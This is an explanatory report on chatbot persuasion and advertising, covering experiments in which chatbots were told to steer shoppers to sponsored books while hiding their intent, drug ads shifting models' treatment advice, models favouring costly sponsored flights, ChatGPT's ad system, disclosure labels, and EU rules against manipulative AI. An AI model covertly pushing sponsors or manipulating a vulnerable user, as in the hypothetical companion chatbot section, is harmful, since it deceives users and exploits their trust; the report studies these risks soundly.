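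Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each of the five groups had about 400 people. The last column of the table shows how well people identified the promoted books afterwards, counting those who noticed no promotion as zero.

| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
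|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top, unlabelled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

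Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself to how often people chose sponsored books. Instructing the chatbot to persuade produced a large increase, and all five models were about equally effective. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they praised it warmly. They also described the other books flatly or added caveats about them, and these two patterns were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. The models rarely made things up.

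The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference is not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 12 points. The researchers tested the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, so the two groups were recruited separately.

After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But roughly two-thirds gave up a book for a dollar when the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so many of them can't have cared much which one they had picked, and people with weak preferences are easy to steer. The result probably applies more to impulse purchases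 than to cars or pensions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced a persuasive chatbot.

### When the advertisement influences the chatbot

Researchers told Salvi's chatbots to promote books, but an advertisement can also change a chatbot's advice without such an instruction. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues, mostly at the Mount Sinai medical school in New York, tested this in *Ad-verse Effects*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. According to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), they gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians and asked which treatment the patient should have. In some runs, they placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case.

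The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four combinations, the share rose from zero to 100%. The team collected 258,559 responses, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the average increase. In a sample of written answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, although the models often repeated its claims.

The advertisement's effect varied widely by model. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a post on a French medical blog, it added more than 20 points for each of Google's three models and between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's, but had no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models. Developers can apparently make models that resist this influence, though the experiment does not show how.

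The advertisements mostly shifted the models' recommendations among medically reasonable treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or inferior drugs. This limits the danger to patients but makes the influence hard to notice, because a doctor who checks the answer will find nothing wrong with it. The experiment did not measure whether patients or doctors would follow the advice. The researchers also put the advertisement in the same text as the question, so the models had to process it. A company could avoid this problem by displaying advertisements beside the answer and keeping them out of the model's input.

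### Would it work outside a study?

The effects on opinion are large at first but mostly disappear. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader 5 to 10 months earlier to rate the same issues again, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The conversations about Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

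A remaining effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is still surprising for one conversation of about 14 minutes. It also weakens the common objection that paid participants give the answer they think the researchers want, because people doing that would have little reason to remember the answer months later. But people who sign up for online studies and agree to discuss politics may be easier to persuade than those who would never do so, and no follow-up survey can correct for that.

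A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Suppose it persuades 5% of voters to have a conversation, and each moves by 13 points. The average shift across the electorate is 0.65 points, and if the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, about 0.1 points remain after ten months. A television commercial that moves each viewer by 1 point and reaches 65% of voters has the same immediate effect. Campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but few people want to spend fifteen minutes discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot.

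That objection is much weaker for shopping. People go to a chatbot to ask which book or washing machine to buy, so the company that runs it already has their attention, and the effect only has to last until they buy. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, so the makers would have a large audience if they sold influence over the answers. This makes the commercial experiment more worrying than the political ones, even though it is smaller and nobody has yet repeated it with expensive products.

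These experiments also don't show what happens when somebody talks to the same persuasive chatbot every day for a year. Repetition might keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might learn to discount the advice, as many do with a salesman they know. To find out, researchers would need to run experiments with people who use chatbots for their own reasons. Such experiments are possible. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), for example, varied patients' use of a chatbot before medical visits and tracked what doctors prescribed. A test of advertising would probably need a chatbot company's help, just as the experiment that removed political advertisements from Facebook in 2020 needed Meta's.

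### Compared with the evidence in 1957 and 2018

Unlike James Vicary, researchers studying persuasive chatbots have assigned people at random and usually published their plans in advance. The data and code from the 2026 contest with debaters are also public. Separate teams have found effects in several countries, on policies, candidates, donations and books. People questioned whether Vicary's popcorn effect existed, but researchers no longer seriously doubt that chatbots can persuade.

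The evidence is also better than it was for psychological targeting when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. In the best-known targeting study, Facebook's software partly decided who saw which advertisement, whereas chatbot researchers controlled which chatbot each participant talked to. By changing one feature at a time, they also found that making many claims matters much more for persuasion than using a personal profile.

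The 2018 evidence was stronger in one respect, though. The targeting study observed people using Facebook as they normally would and counted purchases they made with their own money, whereas nobody in the book experiment paid for a book. The book experiment also didn't show that the chatbot's advice left anyone worse off, since a reader steered towards a sponsored novel may enjoy it as much as the one she would have picked herself.

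## Do labels protect people from advertising inside chatbots?

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October it was selling them in 89 countries. As self-regulation, it promises to label every advertisement and to keep advertising out of the chatbot's answers. So far it seems to have kept the advertisements visibly apart from the answers, but many people overlook similar labels in web search. Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not measurably weaken its persuasion, but telling them that it is trying to change their minds cuts the effect roughly in half.

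### How advertising entered ChatGPT

Microsoft put advertisements in its Bing chatbot in 2023, but ChatGPT had a far larger audience. On 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. People on more expensive plans would see no advertisements.

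OpenAI set out five principles. Advertising would support its mission of making AI widely available. Advertising would not influence answers. Advertisers would not see users' conversations or be able to buy their data. Users could turn off personalisation and would always have some way to avoid advertisements. The company would not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, and would put users' trust ahead of revenue.

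OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone looking for recipes, who might see an advertisement for meal kits, labelled as sponsored, below the answer. People on the free plan could opt out of advertisements but then got fewer free messages a day.

By August OpenAI was selling ads in Britain, Japan, Brazil and several other countries, and that month it announced an expansion to 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*). On 21 October it reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information reported that there were 20,000 advertisers in late August (*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

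### How the system picks an advertisement

Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT to help plan a dinner for twelve. One system writes the answer and another looks for an advertisement, so a fault in the advertising system does not delay the answer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for similar topics, and uses them to find possible matches among the advertisements on file. A language model then interprets the chat and selects candidates, which might include a caterer and a grocery delivery service. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system also runs an auction.

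In February OpenAI said it would put the most relevant advertisement first. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that by the end of August most campaigns were charged per click or optimised for an outcome such as a purchase. Relevance still matters, because people rarely click on irrelevant advertisements, but OpenAI now also has a reason to favour advertisements for whatever people are likely to buy.

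The system can also use a person's past chats, depending on the country and the person's settings. Rijo (2026) notes in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* that personalised targeting was off in the European Economic Area at launch. Advertisers can now use "custom audiences", which usually means giving a platform a list of existing customers to target or exclude. They can supply this data even if, as promised, they never see conversations.

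### The exclusions that did not last

At launch, OpenAI said it would not show advertisements to anyone who said they were under 18 or whom its software estimated to be under 18. It also excluded conversations near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". According to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, it also did not show advertisements to people who were not logged in, or to anyone just after ChatGPT had generated an image.

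OpenAI loosened several of these limits within months. Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported that by May, American advertisers could reach people who were not logged in. The rule on minors still applies to accounts, so it does not cover children who are not logged in. In August OpenAI began allowing some health and finance advertisements, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules since March. In October the company introduced larger visual advertisements, and *Building advertising for the way people use AI* shows them on screen while ChatGPT generates an image.

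*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the marketing software company SE Ranking, found advertisements on 28.69% of commercial healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, against 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. About one advertisement in seven was unrelated to the question. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise on health, because SE Ranking may count a question about which vitamins to buy as healthcare while OpenAI counts it as shopping, and OpenAI had described the exclusion as a rule for its own test. But users cannot see which questions OpenAI counts as health questions, or when that changes.

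Most people still see few advertisements in chatbots. Rijo reports that the advertising data firm Adthena found them on 4.47% of American queries, with one per answer.

### Rivals and a senator's questions

Google has shown advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, since May 2025 on desktop computers. By February 2026 its executives had twice denied plans to put advertisements in its chatbot, Gemini, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for free and Go users*. Meta announced in 2025 that it would use conversations with its chatbot to personalise advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Those advertisements appear outside the chatbot, so the conversation needs no label.

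Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertisements. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises the commitment as no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placement the user has not asked for. Anthropic advertised this policy during the Super Bowl. The promise is also voluntary, and it is cheaper to keep for a company that earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers.

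On 22 January 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He asked whether they planned to put paid recommendations into answers, whether they would use people's conversations for advertising, and whether any commercial agreement would influence how they trained their models. He asked for replies by 12 February, though a single senator cannot force a company to reply.

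Senator Markey's letter to OpenAI, also released by his office, welcomed the plan to place advertisements below the answers but raised two problems that a label would not solve. OpenAI could keep a conversation that someone has with ChatGPT during a personal crisis free of advertising and still use it to choose an advertisement the next day. And if a developer took payment to train its chatbot more heavily on one company's material, the chatbot might favour that company's products in every answer, with no advertisement to label.

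### Has OpenAI kept the answers separate?

The best outside evidence is an audit described in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, Brookings Institution, 2026). *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, from Communicate Online, reports that the researchers used 91 simulated accounts and found the ads "clearly separated from the LLM's response text". Most ads promoted a company rather than a specific product, and retailers and information businesses accounted for about 57% of them.

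Accounts posing as people on lower incomes were more likely to see advertisements. Pricing adds to this difference, because people who pay for a more expensive plan see none. Ninety-one accounts are too few to settle why the lower-income accounts were more likely to see advertisements, but it might reflect the advertisers' choices or the software's predictions about who will click. In 2019, researchers showed that Facebook's delivery software could skew who saw job and housing advertisements even when the advertiser had asked for a broad audience.

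An advertisement can appear in a separate box while the answer above it still favours the advertiser. SE Ranking found that in 96.37% of cases the answer did not cite the advertiser among its sources, which suggests that buying an advertisement does not get a company mentioned. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions with and without a company's campaign running and compare the answers. OpenAI could easily run that test and publish the results, but outsiders cannot control when a campaign starts.

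The concern is reasonable because models readily follow commercial instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts that when Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 models to favour sponsored flights, most recommended one that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper also reports that a short user request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but people have to suspect a bias before they think of asking. Nobody has shown that a large chatbot company gives its models instructions to favour sponsors. As of May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* identified no publicly documented system that auctions space inside the answer.

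OpenAI is also testing a format that makes separating ads from answers less useful. In September it began trying out business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to a Reuters report carried by 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* describes campaigns in which the user talks to the business's own agent. In January, OpenAI had written that people might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying. The agent would be separate from ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI could label it accurately. But it would still be a chatbot trying to sell something, and in experiments the conversation persuades people most.

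### What happened to labels in web search

Web search has had labelled advertisements for more than two decades. Before Google sold any, its founders predicted in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" (quoted in Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*). In 2001 a campaign group, Commercial Alert, complained to the FTC that search engines were mixing paid results with ordinary ones. The FTC did not bring a case, but in 2002 its staff wrote to the search companies and advised them to label paid results clearly.

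Many people did not notice or understand the labels on search ads. In a 2005 Pew survey, 38% of American search users knew that search engines showed both paid and unpaid results, and about one in six said they could always tell which was which. In 2015 the British regulator Ofcom showed children a page of Google results in which an orange box containing the word "Ad" marked the paid links. Only 16% of those aged 8 to 11 and 31% of those aged 12 to 15 identified these links as advertising.

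Adults did poorly too when researchers tested their ability to recognize advertisements instead of asking them about it. Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues showed screenshots of Google results to 1,000 people representative of German internet users and asked them to mark the advertisements and the ordinary results. Only 1.3% marked everything correctly. In a related experiment, people who could not tell the two apart chose advertisements about twice as often as people who could. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their experience with computers, but the result fits the explanation that people click on an advertisement more readily when they think it is an ordinary result.

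The wording of a label also matters. In 2012 Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist randomly varied the labels that people saw on search advertisements. People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked on about a quarter fewer advertisements than people who saw "Sponsored Link" or "Ad". The difference was greatest for people with less education, lower incomes and little experience online.

That result gives a search company a financial reason to choose the vaguer words. In 2013 the FTC's staff wrote to the search companies again because the shading behind the advertisements had become harder to see. They cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognise the advertisements at the top of the page and thought their background was white. Google replaced the shading with a small coloured label, changed the label to green in 2016 and to black on desktop in 2020, and switched to the word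 "Sponsored" in 2022. A rule that only required a label would have allowed all of these versions.

A ChatGPT advertisement is in one way easier to spot than a search advertisement, because it looks different from the prose above it, whereas a search advertisement sits in a list of similar-looking links. But OpenAI controls the design, and nobody outside the company has published a test of how many users recognise the advertisements.

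### When the advertisement is inside the answer

Brian Jay Tang and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, built a chatbot that put personalised product advertisements in its replies, which OpenAI promises not to do. *Ads that talk back* (2025) describes their experiment, in which 179 people used chatbots for everyday tasks. Some versions included these advertisements, with or without a disclosure.

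Participants struggled to notice the advertisements, and even preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. Adding advertisements only slightly reduced the quality of the model's answers, so users could not rely on bad answers to alert them to advertising. When there was a disclosure, people typed their requests to the chatbot rather than clicking on the disclosure to change their settings, much as few people ever used the AdChoices icon on targeted advertisements.

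This study was small and measured what people noticed and preferred, not what they bought. But its results are consistent with those of the 2026 shopping experiment, in which a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on how often people chose promoted books. When the sales pitch is part of the advice, readers who see a label still have to work out which sentences to distrust.

### "This is AI" and "this is trying to persuade you"

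In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether the content of a disclosure matters. Each of 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and used the fact-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, including one not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. It received no information about which disclosure a person had seen, so it could not adapt to it.

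| Group | What people saw | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure (509 people) | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 |
| AI label (494 people) | A card before the chat and a banner during it, identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent (497 people) | The same card with the chatbot's goal, its instructions and its order to hide the goal, and a banner about the goal | 6.3 |

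The card with the AI label used the European Commission's official badge, and people had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds. Afterwards, 97.8% correctly remembered seeing it. The label still made no measurable difference to how far their opinions moved, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The longer card added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position it would argue for. The opinions of people who saw this card moved 6.8 points less than those of people who saw the AI label alone, after statistical adjustment.

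The table shows before-and-after changes, and the study had no control group that chatted about a neutral topic, so the longer disclosure may have removed rather more than half of the persuasion.

**The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI.** In every group, 98% to 99% of people said, when asked, that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered one. In earlier studies, Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Boissin and colleagues found that people who thought they were talking to a human were persuaded about as much as people who knew it was an AI.

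Telling people a chatbot's goal gives them a reason to read its answers differently. Hearing that a bank's loan adviser is human doesn't help a customer, but if she hears that the adviser earns a commission on one of the loans, she will probably ask about the others. Psychologists call this awareness of a persuader's motives *persuasion knowledge*. People who had read about the chatbot's goal were more aware afterwards that it had tried to persuade them, and reported looking for flaws in its arguments more often. They also found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier.

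The result has limits. The longer card disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. People may pay less attention to a card they have seen many times. The researchers used only one model and chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Participants had to exchange at least two messages, but in ordinary life some people would read the card and leave, which would make the disclosure more protective. The chatbot also argued about policy, so the result may not apply to shopping, where someone looking for a novel may be happy with a good recommendation whoever paid for it.

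Even with the full disclosure, people moved 6.3 points. People who saw the longer card also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An advertiser that volunteers such a disclosure loses influence and goodwill that a competitor that doesn't disclose keeps, so self-regulation is unlikely to produce this kind of label.

### What Article 50 requires

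European law has required the weaker kind of disclosure since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people know by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

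Article 50 is binding, but it requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, not that it is promoting a product. A chatbot could identify itself as an AI at the start of every conversation, then steer people towards a sponsor's washing machines, and still comply. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the required disclosure would have added little.

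The duty may do more good where people are unsure, such as on a telephone call with a realistic synthetic voice. The experiment tested neither such calls nor AI-generated posts in a social media feed. For persuasive chatbots, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to include the sponsor's name and, when they are targeted using personal data, an explanation of how. They add that a disclosure of purpose depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, so it would have to be binding and open to audit. Cigarette warnings are easier to police because the government writes them and they appear on every pack.

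### Who should pay for free access?

The industry mainly argues that somebody has to pay for a service that most people use for free. OpenAI says that advertising lets it offer better models and higher limits to people who cannot afford a subscription. When Anthropic mocked chatbot advertising at the Super Bowl, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people". OpenAI also argues that advertisements help small businesses find customers, and that people comparing products may want to see them. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most of the consultancy's panel would tolerate advertisements in return for free access, though they disliked blurring between information and paid promotion.

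This is a serious argument. An advertisement for meal kits below a recipe does little harm, and a student who gets a better model because of the advertising is probably better off. OpenAI reported in March that the test had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. But it did not publish those measures, and people may have dismissed few advertisements because they were not paying attention to them.

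Critics mostly worry about what the advertisements may become, rather than their current form. John Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, called them "harmless enough" and compared them with Google's first advertisements. He expects them to change, because OpenAI has reserved the right to add formats and ways for businesses to interact with users. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the plan, wrote in the *New York Times* that the first version would probably follow the company's principles but later ones might not. She worried about "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", built up by people who thought the chatbot had no other agenda. She disputed that the only choice was between advertising and charging everyone, and suggested that businesses making large profits from AI could subsidise free access.

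OpenAI's advertising targets support the critics' prediction. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company wants $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the first target is about $2 a person and the second about $83, close to the $96 a year of Go costs in the United States. The audience may grow, but OpenAI would still have to earn many times more from each user than it does now. The shopping experiment suggests that a chatbot arguing for sponsored products would sell far more of them than a search page does. OpenAI therefore gives up revenue by keeping advertising out of the answers, and the amount grows as its targets rise.

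## Which laws already limit persuasion by AI?

OpenAI's promise to keep advertising out of ChatGPT's answers is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act sets legal limits. Article 50 mainly requires that people know they are talking to a machine. The Act also bans manipulation by AI that causes significant harm or is likely to. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but it would probably not cover a chatbot that talks somebody into buying a washing machine they don't need. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. The United States has no federal ban of this kind. It relies on the FTC's general powers and on state laws about companion chatbots, which are designed for an ongoing personal relationship rather than a task.

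### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI. Point (a) covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, and point (b) covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the European Commission's first draft of point (a) covered only subliminal techniques meant to change behaviour. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers techniques that distort behaviour unintentionally.

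In non-binding guidelines of 4 February 2025, the Commission explained how it interprets the bans (Radel-Cormann, *Prohibited AI practices*, 2025). An invented case shows how hard the conditions are to meet. A boy of 15 has just moved to a new school and knows nobody there. Every evening he talks to a companion chatbot, whose free version forgets each conversation. When he types goodnight, the chatbot replies that it is sad because it won't remember him tomorrow, and that a memory upgrade for €9.99 a month would let it remember. He buys the upgrade and, after similar messages, a voice and extra hours. In eight months he spends about €300 and loses touch with his old friends.

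An authority would first have to identify a prohibited technique. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice or words hidden under other sounds, would have been familiar in 1957, and none of them fits the chatbot. Manipulative techniques, as the Commission reads the term, exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation, and a technique can count even if its target is aware of it but cannot resist. The goodnight message could plausibly count. Even if the company didn't plan it, and the software learned from sales data that sad goodbyes lead users to buy upgrades, the ban could still apply unless the result was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

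The company would reply that the boy knows he is talking to software, that the price is clear, and that the chatbot really will forget him without the upgrade. The Commission accepts part of this argument. It does not treat ordinary advertising as manipulation, because many advertising techniques are transparent and leave people free to decide. The ban does not cover an AI system that appeals to emotion if the system is transparent and gives accurate information. The chatbot's claim about memory is accurate but its claim to be sad is not, and the case might depend on whether a 15-year-old takes the sadness as play.

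The Commission also exempts a chatbot that gives misleading information because it hallucinates, provided the company has warned users that this can happen. This could matter for political persuasion, since the most persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested got many facts wrong. A campaign using such a chatbot could point to the usual notice that the chatbot makes mistakes.

Next, the technique must materially distort behaviour. Under point (a), it must do so by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission bases its reading of distortion on the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, under which a likely effect on the average consumer is enough. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer is a poor standard for judging a message that software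 wrote for one particular person.

Nobody can show from one boy's account what he would have bought without the sad goodbyes. A company could measure how the message affects sales across its users by sending it to a random half and comparing the two groups, as the researchers did in the shopping experiment with sponsored books. App companies run such tests routinely, so the best evidence may be in the company's own files, as it was with cigarettes.

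Point (b) would be easier to use, because it does not mention informed decisions. An authority would have to show that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability due to the boy's age and distorted his behaviour. His loneliness would not count, because point (b) has a closed list of vulnerabilities. If the customer were a lonely widower of 45 with a good income, the authority would have to rely on point (a) instead.

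### Where the case would probably fail

Both bans require significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. The Commission judges whether harm is significant by its severity, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. A loss of €300 hurts a schoolboy, but a refund would reverse it. The FTC can add up small losses across many customers when it argues that a practice is unfair. Article 5 seems to leave less room for this, since the Future of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines as requiring a material and significant effect on the individual in each case. A company that took €300 from each of 100,000 teenagers might therefore fall outside the bans.

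The boy's withdrawal from his friends is a better argument. The Commission says that risks acceptable for adults are often unacceptable for children, and two of its examples come close to his case. One is a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges. The other is a therapeutic chatbot that uses the limited intellectual capacities of people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. One permitted example is a music service that detects a listener's mood and suggests songs to match, while avoiding too much depressing material.

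The authority would also need to show that the technique plausibly changed the boy's behaviour and that this change plausibly caused the harm. Lonely teenagers are probably more likely to download a companion chatbot, so the boy might have lost touch with his friends anyway. Researchers who followed teenagers' exposure to tobacco advertising had the same difficulty. Plausibility is a lower standard than proof, but the company could weaken the authority's case by showing that it gave users controls, complied with other laws and followed industry standards.

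The political experiments are the best evidence on AI persuasion, but these conditions make them nearly useless under Article 5. Someone whose support for nuclear power rises ten points after a chat with an AI has not obviously suffered harm. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm.

An older law might protect the boy better. The 2005 directive's blacklist forbids advertisements that directly urge children to buy something, regardless of their effect. An authority would have to show that the goodnight message was an advertisement and that it directly urged him to buy. A hint about the upgrade might not qualify, but "buy memory so I can remember you" probably would.

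Companies that breach Article 5 of the EU AI Act face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2025, but apparently none has yet announced one for manipulation. The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot was imposed under data protection law, which did not require the regulator to show that the chatbot had manipulated anybody. In 2025 Italy's data regulator fined the company behind Replika €5 million because the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data and did not check users' ages.

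### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific duties for digital sellers. Any breach of these duties would be unfair in itself, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so an authority would not have to prove that it affected anyone's decisions. Becoming a regulation also matters for enforcement, because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly.

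| Provision | Rule | Possible effect on a chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | No online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, plus a blacklist of designs | It could not keep pressing a user who has refused an upgrade |
| Article 12 | No advertisements chosen by profiling people the seller is reasonably certain are minors, or by using sensitive data | The limit would apply even if the chatbot is not a platform under the Digital Services Act |
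| Article 13 | No profile-based prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable people | It could not charge a lonely teenager more for the same upgrade |
| Article 17 | Users must be able to turn off features that encourage compulsive use | The duty covers some AI interactions |
| Article 26 | Controls on software that makes contracts for consumers | A shopping agent would have to disclose who pays it |

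The blacklist starts with ten designs, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). The Commission could add to this list by *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Until now, only a full legislative procedure could change the blacklist. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but think it should cover the whole blacklist, not only its digital part.

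It is less clear whether Article 10 would cover the goodnight message. The rule concerns how a trader designs, organises or operates an interface, so it plainly covers a cancel button hidden in grey type. A company could argue that a chatbot's replies are content and that its interface is the window around them. That distinction would be hard to maintain for a product that consists almost entirely of conversation, but a court would have to settle it.

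The proposal changes two definitions in ways that would help the boy and the widower. It treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a chatbot that makes someone feel guilty about logging off could break the law without selling anything. It also widens the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include anyone in a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair" their judgement. A recently bereaved man might qualify, whereas Article 5(b) of the AI Act does not protect him.

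Article 17 on addictive design would also be new. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, write that the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text. It now appears in two, this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed a few weeks earlier to protect children online. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), the leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act covered AI systems that simulate human relationships to prolong interaction, which describes the companion chatbot well. But the main remedy is an off switch, which the boy is unlikely to use because the chatbot is his only company.

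### Agents that buy things

The rules on AI agents come closest to the problem of sponsored advice. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry, explains how Article 26 would work. When people first use an agent that can make contracts for them, they would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user chose to confirm none.

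An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore order the washing powder on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask every time. This requirement does more than a label because it interrupts the sale and makes the provider's service less convenient. It would also reward companies for taking no money from merchants.

Article 26 covers only software that can act for the consumer with legal effect, and it exempts financial services. It would seem not to cover a chatbot like the one in the shopping experiment, which recommended books and then let people choose one themselves. The general duty to make commercial intent clear would still apply to such a chatbot, but labels had no clear effect in that experiment.

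### What the Commission left out

The most important omission is a ban on advertising that targets people's weaknesses. In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on targeting that exploits personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The Commission's explanatory memorandum still lists "online profiling, especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited" among the problems it was asked to tackle. The preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on such advertising, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 does not contain one.

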